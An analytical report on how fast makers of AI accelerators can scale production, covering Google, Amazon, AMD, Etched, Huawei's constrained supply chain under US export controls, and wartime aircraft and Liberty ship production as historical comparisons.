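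In November 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said that Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of Broadcom-designed TPU 8i chips by about a million, mostly of the more expensive version (新浪网's *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026)). This figure also comes from industry checks, and Google could make up some of the difference with other models.

Forecasts of TPU volume for 2027 vary too much to settle the question. JPMorgan forecast 5 million in January, while *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports a forecast of 8.8 million. Fubon says Google plans 12 million to 15 million for 2028, about as many accelerators as Fubon expects Nvidia to sell. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million of them because TSMC's CoWoS lines are sold out through 2027 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million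 TPUs*).

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, became available in 2019. Trainium2, the first to reach very large numbers, followed in late 2024. These are Epoch AI's estimates of deliveries:

| Period | Trainium1 and Inferentia | Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 to 1 million | about 300,000 |
| First half of 2025 | – | about 450,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | – | about 650,000 |

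The wide range for the older chips matters little because each has only about 30% of Trainium2's computing power. Amazon's 2024 total is between 240,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents.

Morgan Stanley's latest forecasts imply about 1.7 million Trainium3 chips in 2026. Each is rated at about 1.3 times the speed of an H100, so together they equal about 2.2 million H100s, five to nine times the 2024 total. At that pace, a tenfold rise in computing capacity would take two to three years. The number of chips would grow at most about threefold from 2024 to 2026.

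Most of Trainium2's growth came from one customer, Anthropic. By October 2025 Amazon had almost 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in Project Rainier, a group of data centres used by Anthropic, and expected more than a million by the end of the year (TrendForce's *AWS’s Trainium3 Reportedly Draws Interest from Large, Mid-Sized Clients, Ramping Early ’26*). Epoch AI guesses that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Amazon also helped to fund Anthropic, as one of its largest investors.

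### AMD's Instinct

AMD launched its Instinct accelerators in 2017 but sold few of them for AI until the MI300X came out in December 2023. AMD had advantages that a start-up lacks, including decades of experience with GPUs, a long relationship with TSMC and customers for its server processors.

Sales of AMD's MI300X grew quickly at first. Epoch AI estimates that revenue from AMD's Instinct line, which includes the MI300X, rose from about $0.7 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.8 billion in the fourth. Based on Epoch's price estimates, AMD sold roughly 350,000 to 500,000 accelerators that year, so an established chip company can go from launch to several hundred thousand units in about 12 months.

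Revenue then fell to between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025. American export controls blocked the version AMD had designed for China, and the MI325X, which had more memory, sold poorly because it arrived at about the same time as Nvidia's much faster B200. The next model, the MI350, raised revenue to between $1.7 billion and $2.4 billion in the third quarter. That was 2.4 to 3.4 times the figure for early 2024, far short of a tenfold rise.

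AMD's fall in early 2025 came mainly from weak demand for its chip at the time, not from its suppliers. Google and Amazon largely avoid this risk because they are their own customers.

### Etched's first rack

Etched was founded in 2022. When it announced its first product on 30 June 2026, it had more than 400 engineers, many of them from Nvidia, Google, Broadcom, TSMC and SK Hynix. Mujtaba (2026), in *Etched Pulls 400+ Engineers From NVIDIA, TSMC & More*, reports that the company had taped out its chip earlier that year on a 5nm-family process, had built its first racks and was opening a factory in Taiwan. Etched called the first version of the chip, A0, a success, which would put it among the small minority of projects that avoid a redesign.

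Etched's schedule was fast. Wafers and packaging normally take five to seven months, so Etched must have taped out by early February, unless TSMC rushed the wafers. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Стартап Etched за 26 дней удвоил оценку до $21 млрд* that by 18 August a rack was running real work in a data centre belonging to the trading company Jane Street. Jane Street had also led Etched's latest funding round. An investor has more reason than an ordinary customer to try an unproven product, so the delivery is better evidence that the hardware works than that demand for it is strong.

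One rack is far from volume production. Etched has more than $1 billion in contracts. If its racks cost about as much as Nvidia's, roughly $3 million for 72 GPUs, those contracts would cover about 24,000 accelerators, less than half of the 50,000 a year at which the hypothetical entrant starts. Etched has not said how many accelerators it has made, and its performance figures come from the company itself.

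The table compares the five records. Its third column gives the first year in which a maker is known to have shipped more than 100,000 accelerators, though some may have done so earlier.

| Maker | First accelerator | Over 100,000 a year | Tenfold rise in units | Tenfold rise in computing power | What it already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2007 | 2022 | About 4 years | Under 2 years | GPUs, software and thousands of customers |
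| Google | 2015 | 2023 | Not between 2024 and 2026 | About 2 years | Its own services and Broadcom's help |
| Amazon | 2019 | 2024 | Not between 2024 and 2026 | 2–3 years | A chip design group, a cloud business and Anthropic |
| AMD | 2017 | 2024 | Not between early 2024 and late 2025 | Not between early 2024 and late 2025 | GPUs and a long relationship with TSMC |
| Etched | 2026 | Not yet | – | – | About $1.8 billion from investors |

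By these dates, Google, Amazon and AMD took five to eight years to go from a first chip to large volume, and Nvidia took 15. But demand for AI accelerators was small before 2023, and an entrant with a good chip in 2026 does not have to wait for it to grow.

### Software limits sales

Software affects how many finished accelerators a company can sell, but the smallest-input rule does not include it, because a foundry can make a chip that nobody can program.

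Developers usually write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch. The framework hands each operation to a kernel, a small program tuned for one type of chip. Nvidia has been developing its kernels and its programming system, CUDA, since 2007. A new maker has to supply its own kernels, a compiler that translates models for its chip, and software that lets thousands of chips exchange data. Its engineers can start this work on a simulator before tape-out, but they need real chips for the final tuning.

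The customer also has to adapt its models to the new accelerator and test them. If that takes 20 engineers a year and costs $10 million, and each accelerator saves $5,000 compared with an Nvidia GPU, a customer that buys 1,000 saves only $5 million and loses money overall, while one that buys 100,000 saves $500 million. This is probably why Trainium2 went mainly to what Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called a small number of very large customers, even though he said it gave 30% to 40% better performance for the price than the alternatives.

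Smaller customers have mostly stayed with Nvidia. Mark Boroditsky, head of sales at the cloud company Nebius, said that about 99% of its customers' demand was for Nvidia GPUs, and that the few who asked about TPUs were mostly former Google users (TrendForce). The 99% figure overstates Nvidia's share of the market, because a customer who wants TPUs would naturally go to Google. Nvidia also has a strategic partnership with Nebius.

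A good rival chip can lower the prices Nvidia's customers pay even if they don't buy it. SemiAnalysis says that before OpenAI had installed any TPUs, it saved about 30% on its computing costs because it could threaten to switch to them.

Weak demand limited sales of Intel's Gaudi accelerators, even though Intel had no trouble getting them made. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million, which it blamed partly on software that was hard to use. It then aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's. In mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory, and Epoch AI doubts that it came close to its 2025 target.

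The shortage has weakened this limit for now. Nvidia could meet only about 70% of demand in August 2026, so some customers had to either move their models to another chip or go without. An entrant that relies on customers who don't want to wait for Nvidia may lose them once Nvidia can deliver on time.

### Do new makers need their own demand?

One view is that any maker can grow as fast as Nvidia once it reaches volume production, since they all use the same suppliers. Google's record fits this view well. From 2024 to 2026, Nvidia's computing power probably rose about sixfold or somewhat more, while Google's rose more than tenfold and Amazon's five- to ninefold. Google and Amazon had smaller starting points, which made fast growth easier, but being newer to the business did not hold either company back.

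However, Google and Amazon also had their own money and a use for the chips. Companies without an assured buyer did much worse. AMD and Intel could both afford large orders and knew how to get chips made, but AMD's sales stalled for two quarters and Intel's never grew much.

Money and internal demand don't guarantee fast growth either. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but Epoch AI thinks most were early models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

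The Chinese designer Cambricon has grown quickly by selling to other companies. It sold about 25,000 of its main accelerator in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, which would be a twentyfold rise in two years. One buyer, widely thought to be TikTok's owner ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue in 2024. Export controls then kept Nvidia's H20, Cambricon's strongest competitor, out of China, and Cambricon gained several more large customers. Few entrants in other countries can expect similar protection from competition.

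MediaTek may be a similar case outside China. FundaAI expects it to ship 400,000 TPUs for Google in 2026 and at least 2.5 million in 2027, more than six times as many. TSMC was reportedly planning to increase CoWoS capacity for MediaTek's Google work more than sevenfold by 2027 (TrendForce's *MediaTek Reportedly Secures Google v7e, v8e TPU Orders* (2025)). MediaTek has never sold accelerators in volume, but Google has promised to use the chips it makes.

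These fast growers all have a large buyer that committed early. That buyer can be another company, as OpenAI is for Cerebras. The sample is small and leans towards success, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest designers. Its figures would not include a start-up that found a big customer and still failed.

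## Huawei and the cost of building a separate supply chain

Huawei has the assured demand that helped Google, Amazon and Cambricon grow. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company expects its Ascend accelerators to bring in about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders it already has from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Its difficulty is supply. Export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC and the three HBM makers, and cut its Chinese foundry off from EUV machines, so Huawei has to find replacements for all of them.

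### What the export controls cover

The United States has tightened its rules in stages, usually after Chinese buyers or Nvidia had adapted to the previous version.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Stops TSMC from making chips for Huawei |
| October 2022 | Bans exports to China of accelerators as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better |
| October 2023 | Bans the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China |
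| December 2024 | Restricts exports of HBM to China |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, the next version designed for China |
| December 2025 | Announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to China |

Controls on chipmaking machines began under the first Trump administration, and the Biden administration extended them.

McGuire (2025) calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. After the H200 decision, Nvidia received licences and orders, but Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the company had not shipped any of the chips. American regulators required buyers to use them only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

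The next dispute is over older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, some of which ASML can still sell to China. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026), the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict immersion DUV systems, the most advanced kind, as well as support for machines already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their own rules. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and it was still a proposal at the end of that month.

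### Repeated exposures at SMIC

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the processor dies for Huawei's current accelerator, the Ascend 950. It uses a 7nm-class process called N+3 and prints every layer with DUV light.

One DUV exposure can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres from centre to centre, but the finest wires on a 7nm-class chip are about 40 nanometres apart. The fab therefore prints every second line, etches it, and then prints the lines in between. Finer layers can need four passes, which take about four times as long as one pass on the lithography machines, the fab's scarcest equipment. The passes also have to line up. If the gaps between wires should be 20 nanometres and the second pattern lands 3 nanometres off, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23, and the narrow ones are more likely to short-circuit.

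Every added step is another chance for a particle to land on the wafer. Suppose the repeated exposures add 120 steps and each adds 0.001 fatal defects per square centimetre. The defect density rises by 0.12, and under the Poisson formula a 4 square centimetre die yields 38% fewer good chips. But TSMC's first 7nm process also used only DUV and reached a density of about 0.09, so the method can work well for an experienced manufacturer. It is much harder at 5nm. TechRepublic's *Huawei Touts ’62 Times Quicker’ AI Chips to Overwhelm Nvidia* reports that, according to Jefferies analysts, Huawei's attempt to make the Ascend 910D on a 5nm process collapsed because of poor yields.

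SMIC doesn't publish yields for Ascend dies, but Huawei's design choices suggest that they are a problem. Its 2025 accelerator, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI (2026) thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield as it came to rely more heavily on SMIC. To show the effect of size, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 square millimetre phone processors work. That implies a defect density of 0.26 and gives these results for dies without spare cores:

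| Accelerator | Dies on a wafer | Yield | Accelerators per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 77 | 18% | 7 |
| 950 | 137 | 35% | 24 |

The smaller dies give more than three times as many accelerators from the same wafer, but each 950 does less arithmetic than a 910C.

Wafers are probably not Huawei's tightest limit. At 24 accelerators per wafer, SMIC would need fewer than 5,000 wafers a month to supply a million 950s a year, even if a fifth of the packages failed. Estimates of its capacity are far higher, though they disagree. SemiAnalysis forecast 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei put all of China's 7nm and 5nm output at under 20,000 in February 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years and 500,000 more by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).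 Phone processors take some of these wafers, but SMIC's yield would have to be about a quarter of the assumed figure before Ascends alone used up the lower estimate.

Slow production is a larger handicap. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer at SMIC takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC on similar nodes. That allows one and a half rounds of learning from finished chips a year instead of four.

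### Dies that TSMC made by mistake

Huawei also got processor dies from TSMC, despite the ban. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers in 2024 through the company Sophgo. McGuire puts the total at nearly three million Ascend dies over 2023 and 2024. The two figures are roughly compatible. If a wafer cost $10,000, Huawei bought 50,000 of them. At TSMC's defect density, they would contain about two million good 910-series dies, or more if spare cores made some defective dies usable.

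Each 910C needs two dies, so three million dies would be enough for 1.5 million accelerators. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies inside. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that this stock would run out within nine months and that SMIC would have enough capacity to take over by then.

Huawei's production growth up to 2025 is weak evidence of how fast a separate supply chain can grow, because much of it depended on parts from the supply chain Huawei was trying to replace.

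### The memory stockpile

Chinese companies also stocked up on HBM before the controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks in the last few months of 2024, mostly older 16-gigabyte Samsung stacks, and assumes that 80% of the total, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used about 7.6 million, allowing for a packaging yield of 80%. At the same yield, the 2.8 million left would make 280,000 910Cs, which take eight stacks each.

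Smugglers supplied additional memory. Epoch AI estimates the amount from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, a method it calls highly speculative. If the estimate is right, some of the 910Cs made in 2025 used smuggled memory, which left enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 in 2026.

These are Epoch AI's central estimates for 2026:

| Accelerator | Where the memory comes from | Units |
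|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese, similar to the memory in phones | 750,000 |
| 910C | The stockpile, stretched by smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Total output is 1.5 million accelerators, a third of which depend on foreign memory. These are the 910Cs, and they provide roughly 43% of the computing power because each has more than one and a half times the peak arithmetic speed of a 950. Huawei can't repeat the 910C output in 2027 once the stockpile is gone.

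The 950 comes in two versions because of this shortage. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory running at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the 910C's. Huawei calls it in-house HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to phone memory, partly because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the processor dies for HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR for reading prompts, where slow memory matters less. It saves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes a second and is meant for writing answers and training.

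### Making HBM in China

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, began making small quantities of HBM3E, the memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), summarising Reuters, reported that CXMT would start mass production at the end of the year. CXMT's stacks have eight layers and perform more like HBM3, the previous generation.

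CXMT's HBM3E yield was still very low. HardverFokusz.hu reports about 30% for making the DRAM dies and 70% for stacking them, or 21% overall. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) puts the yield at 20% to 30%. If a wafer holds 500 dies, a 21% yield gives about 13 eight-layer stacks, enough for three 950DTs, while a 60% yield would give 37 stacks. A commercial supplier with a choice would normally wait for a better yield before starting volume production, so CXMT's decision suggests that Chinese buyers are short enough of memory to accept the cost.

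CXMT's timetable also casts some doubt on the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026. Unless CXMT was already making older HBM in volume, some of those accelerators probably won't be made until 2027.

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. That twentyfold rise in three years would be faster than TSMC's expansion of CoWoS, but it would start from a tiny base, since world HBM capacity was somewhat below 450,000 wafers a month in late 2025. Huawei will have to share CXMT's output with Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

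### How many Ascends?

Estimates of Ascend output for 2025 differ fourfold.

| Year | Ascend accelerators | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200,000 | US Department of Commerce, June 2025 |
| 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | SemiAnalysis, as McGuire reports it |
| 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| 2026 | 1 million, or 2 million at most | McGuire, December 2025 |
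| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| 2027 | 2 million, or 4 million at most | McGuire, December 2025 |

Some of the difference probably comes from what each estimate counts. The Commerce Department estimated what China could make, while Epoch AI counts every Ascend, including those with TSMC dies and Korean memory. The lower figures also date from the middle of 2025, when few outsiders knew how much memory Huawei had stockpiled. McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI later published the same number as its central estimate.

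Less data is available for 2024. Epoch AI's memory calculation covers about 910,000 Ascends made in late 2024 and 2025. Subtracting 2025 production leaves about 110,000 for the last months of 2024, which suggests a rate of a few hundred thousand a year.

Huawei's reported plans for 2026 have changed. In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources said the company would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). At two dies each, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 accelerators. By March 2026, insiders were citing a figure of about 750,000 for the 950PR alone, with full shipments starting in the second half of the year (RTHK, 2026). Epoch AI notes that its total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship.

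Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). It has not published production volumes for that year. The 960 should have twice the computing power of the 950, but SMIC will make it on the same N+3 process, so most of the gain has to come from more silicon in each package. That uses more wafers per accelerator and makes packaging failures more expensive.

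### Huawei and Nvidia

Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in the number of accelerators than in computing power. For 2026 Epoch AI estimates:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4 |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator | 0.6 | 3.9 | 7 |

Fubon Research's higher estimate of Nvidia's shipments, 8.2 million, would widen the gap. McGuire used different assumptions and reached a similar result, expecting Huawei to make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 even if it produced two million accelerators. Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's is therefore a safer estimate than either company's unit count.

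The 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Part of the reason is that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC 3nm process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips are equal in memory speed per dollar. The assumed price for the 950DT may already be too low, because Huawei raised the chip's price by 60% in 2026, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

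Huawei makes up for weaker accelerators by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends, compared with 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack, and a system due at the end of 2026 will link up to 8,192. Tom's Hardware reports that the CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Connecting more accelerators also does not solve a shortage of them.

### How soon could the gap close?

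Epoch AI and McGuire expect the shortage of HBM and machines to limit Huawei's production for years. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese HBM alone would support about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and around a million in 2028. That is an eightfold rise in two years, as fast as any accelerator maker has managed recently. But Huawei's total for 2026 is already 880,000, because it also uses foreign HBM and the slower memory in the 950PR. The growth in Chinese HBM would mostly replace supply that Huawei is about to lose. Meanwhile, Nvidia would approach 100 million H100-equivalents.

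Epoch AI also separates the causes of that gap. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11 times and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so weak processors replace scarce memory as Huawei's main problem. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and still raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

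The main reasons to expect faster progress are China's willingness to pay for it and a market with little foreign competition. Huawei is adding two fabs of its own and has set up a toolmaking company, SiCarrier. Chinese AI companies that can't get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to help fix Huawei's software, and DeepSeek worked with Huawei's engineers to adapt its V4 model to Ascend before releasing it in April 2026. The Straits Times quotes Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst, who thinks better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap. The controls also don't cover some of the equipment Huawei needs, including most of the machines for bonding one die on top of another.

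Events in 2026 support parts of both arguments. Huawei made far more accelerators in 2025 and 2026 than most forecasters had expected, and it brought the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). CXMT started HBM3E sooner than some had predicted. But when Huawei announced the new dates, it acknowledged that it could not keep up with demand. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs in one data centre, half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Leading Chinese developers also still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek could not complete a training run of an earlier model, R2, on Ascend, even with Huawei's engineers on site to help.

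Guaranteed demand has helped Huawei's sales, but demand can't have limited output in a year when the company raised prices by 60% and still had a queue. The evidence on supply matters more, and CXMT's 21% yield supports the pessimists' view until at least 2028. That yield is also the most important figure to track, because doubling it would double the number of HBM stacks without any new machines, and a yield that low usually has large, fixable causes.

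New controls could slow Huawei further. SMIC is unusually dependent on DUV machines because its process uses repeated exposures, and those machines need parts and maintenance. If the MATCH Act became law and the Netherlands complied, SMIC would have trouble expanding and keeping its existing lines running. Dutch opposition makes that less likely, at least for now.

Huawei's plan after 2028 relies on LogicFolding, its method of stacking two or more layers of processor circuits. Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, said in May 2026 that the method would match a 1.4nm process by 2031 (Fortune, 2026). Huawei says its first folded phone processor, in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same area. Stacking large dies is much harder. At the defect density used above, about half of two-layer stacks of phone processors would work, but only 1% to 2% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies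 would. A maker that bonds whole wafers can't avoid this problem by stacking only good dies. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030.

China may have far more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese companies raise their HBM wafer capacity 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

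## Earlier industries that raised output tenfold

Even in an optimistic forecast, Huawei needs about four years to raise its output 14- to 20-fold. American aircraft factories and shipyards managed a tenfold rise in a year or two around the Second World War, as did Pfizer and BioNTech with a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. Chinese solar-cell makers grew almost as fast in the 2000s, while Samsung took longer to break into memory chips. The foundry GlobalFoundries gave up on 7nm chips in 2018 despite having wealthy owners.

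A new accelerator company has some of the advantages that helped the successful producers. It can use machines that other companies have built and a process that already works, and it can sometimes find a customer who pays in advance. But it rarely has idle factories to convert, a simple product or a design that will sell for years.

### American aircraft, 1939 to 1944

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft, about as many planes of all kinds as the United States had built since the Wright brothers' first flight. American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, and 96,318 in 1944. Other counts give just over 2,000 for 1939, probably because they include more types of aircraft.

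From July 1940 to March 1941 the factories built 6,933 military aircraft, a rate of about 9,200 a year. That was ten times the lower figure for 1939, and reaching it took about a year and a half. A tenfold rise from the higher 1939 figure took a little over two years. The next tenfold rise, from 9,200 a year to more than 96,000, took about three and a half years.

Counting planes only roughly measures the work involved, because a four-engine bomber takes far more labour and metal than a trainer. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, recommends measuring airframe weight instead, for much the same reason that analysts convert accelerators into H100-equivalents. By weight, annual output rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, or tenfold about every 2.8 years.

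In July 1940 American and British officials planned for 12,899 aircraft over the next nine months, but the factories delivered 54% of that number. Many of the planes were also of little use in combat. At the end of March 1941 the Air Corps' main combat force had 543 combat aircraft, of which it considered 38 fit to fight a modern enemy.

The US Army also had to wait for planes made in its own country. The British had 8,275 on order by July 1940, and the US government let them order 6,118 more and gave them priority. Of the 33,467 aircraft scheduled for delivery by April 1942, 43% were for Britain.

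The United States had plenty of spare workers and factories it could convert. About one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and employment in airframe factories rose from 59,000 that year to 939,000 in 1943. Car makers stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942 and switched their factories to engines, aircraft parts and other weapons. The government also paid for new aircraft plants in places with workers to spare, such as Oklahoma City and Fort Worth. A new accelerator company has no similar reserve. The closest thing to an idle factory is an older fab, and TSMC is already converting its own 5nm machines to 3nm work.

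The government carried the risk of weak demand. In 1940 officials were already worrying about what the factories would do after the first orders. General Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, proposed ordering 15,000 more planes just to keep the factories busy, and suggested selling the surplus to South American countries, giving it away or melting it down. By the spring of 1944 the factories were making more aircraft than the armed forces could use. A customer willing to melt down the product removes almost all the risk of expanding, but no accelerator maker has one. Even OpenAI's contract with Cerebras pays for computing that OpenAI expects to use.

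Pressure to fill orders also made some factories more efficient. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) studies wartime aircraft production lines using newly digitised records. Because productive plants might attract more orders, the study isolates the effect of demand by using changes in military strategy, which shifted orders between aircraft types regardless of how the plants were performing. Extra orders raised the amount a line produced from the same labour and equipment, mainly in plants already close to their limits. Managers improved their methods, sent work to other companies and reduced absenteeism. Chip suppliers that are short of capacity have the same incentive to improve, although TSMC has run its newest fabs hard for years and may have fewer easy improvements left.

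### Liberty ships

Merchant shipbuilding grew even faster than aircraft production. American yards delivered merchant ships with a total carrying capacity of about 1 million tons in 1941 and about 19 million tons in 1943, so the tenfold rise took less than two years.

The Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel, made up much of the total. Sixteen yards built 2,580 of the standard version in four years, the largest production run of any ship design. The government ordered the ships and paid for the yards, many of which were new. The Calship yard in Los Angeles, where work began in January 1941, delivered its first ship 13 months later. By May 1944 it had delivered 336, an average of almost 13 a month.

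Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, gives the time from laying the keel to delivery at the four largest yards:

| Yard | First ship | Last ship | Fastest ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 273 days | 48 days | 31 days |
| Richmond No. 2 | 159 days | 27 days | 7 days |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 244 days | 40 days | 28 days |
| Oregon | 253 days | 25 days | 20 days |

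The seven-day ship was a publicity stunt, and the next fastest at that yard took 25 days. Labour per ship also fell. Calship used 1.73 million hours on its first ship and 475,000 on its last.

The scarcest part of a shipyard was the ways, the berths where workers assembled the hull. A yard with 14 ways can launch about 50 ships a year if each hull occupies its berth for 100 days, and about 200 if each takes 25 days. The yards therefore moved as much work as possible off the ways. Welders built large sections in workshops and open areas behind them, and cranes lifted the finished sections into place. TSMC applies the same idea to packaging by making its silicon bridges separately.

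The Liberty ship's design also stayed the same. Calship was still delivering the ships more than two years after its first, and a yard could keep using its tools and its workers' experience throughout. An Nvidia generation leads for about two years, so an entrant that needs two years to master production of a chip will finish as its customers start asking for the next one.

### How much did the shipbuilders learn?

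The Liberty programme became a famous example of learning by doing, and the economist Robert Lucas called it the best evidence of its kind. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping compared 15 yards and found that each doubling of a yard's cumulative output was associated with an 11% to 34% rise in what it could produce with the same labour and number of shipways. This looks like Wright's law in a very clean experiment, since many yards were building the same ship.

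Thompson went through uncatalogued records in the US National Archives and found three problems with this reading. The first is that Rapping measured a yard's capital by its number of ways, which hardly changed once the yard was built, even though yards kept adding other equipment. At Calship, the first $9.1 million paid for 14 ways and their supporting facilities, but the government eventually approved about three times that amount. The later money bought more workshops, larger cranes and automatic welding equipment. Because equipment grew along with cumulative output, Rapping's method credited experience with improvements that came from the added equipment.

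Thompson argues that experience did not contribute indirectly by showing managers which equipment to buy, since the large investments at Calship followed sudden increases in government orders, such as the one after Pearl Harbor.

Quality also fell. More than a tenth of the Liberty ships developed fractures, some disastrous, because of poor supervision and defective welding by workers who were paid extra for speed. Ships that took less labour to build were more likely to crack, so Rapping was not quite right to treat the ships as identical.

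Finally, the yards began building ships before the yards themselves were finished, so the first ships would have taken far longer than later ones in any case. Thompson estimates that slow work on the first dozen or so ships accounts for perhaps half of the wartime rise in productivity.

In the 1997 draft, Thompson concluded that these causes left almost nothing for learning to explain at Calship. The published version, Thompson (2001) in the *Journal of Political Economy*, is more cautious. It reports that estimates of learning change substantially once the new capital figures are included, and that part of the productivity gain came at the expense of quality. The later version is safer to rely on, partly because Calship was only one of sixteen yards.

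A new accelerator maker could make both mistakes. If it assumes that costs will fall with each doubling of output, it may not budget for the test machines and packaging equipment that would produce much of the fall. It could also speed up production by checking chips less thoroughly. If its testing company cut the final oven test from several hours to one, the same ovens could handle several times as many chips, but some weak chips would fail in customers' data centres.

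### Samsung's memory chips

In February 1983 Samsung's chairman, Lee Byung-chul, decided to invest heavily in memory chips, with no wartime government to buy them. At the time, South Korea did little more than assemble chips for foreign companies. According to *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics* (Kim, 1997), Samsung then licensed the designs of two DRAM chips from the American company Micron, opened an office in Silicon Valley to develop others, and had a working 64-kilobit DRAM by November 1983. It was exporting the chip a year later.

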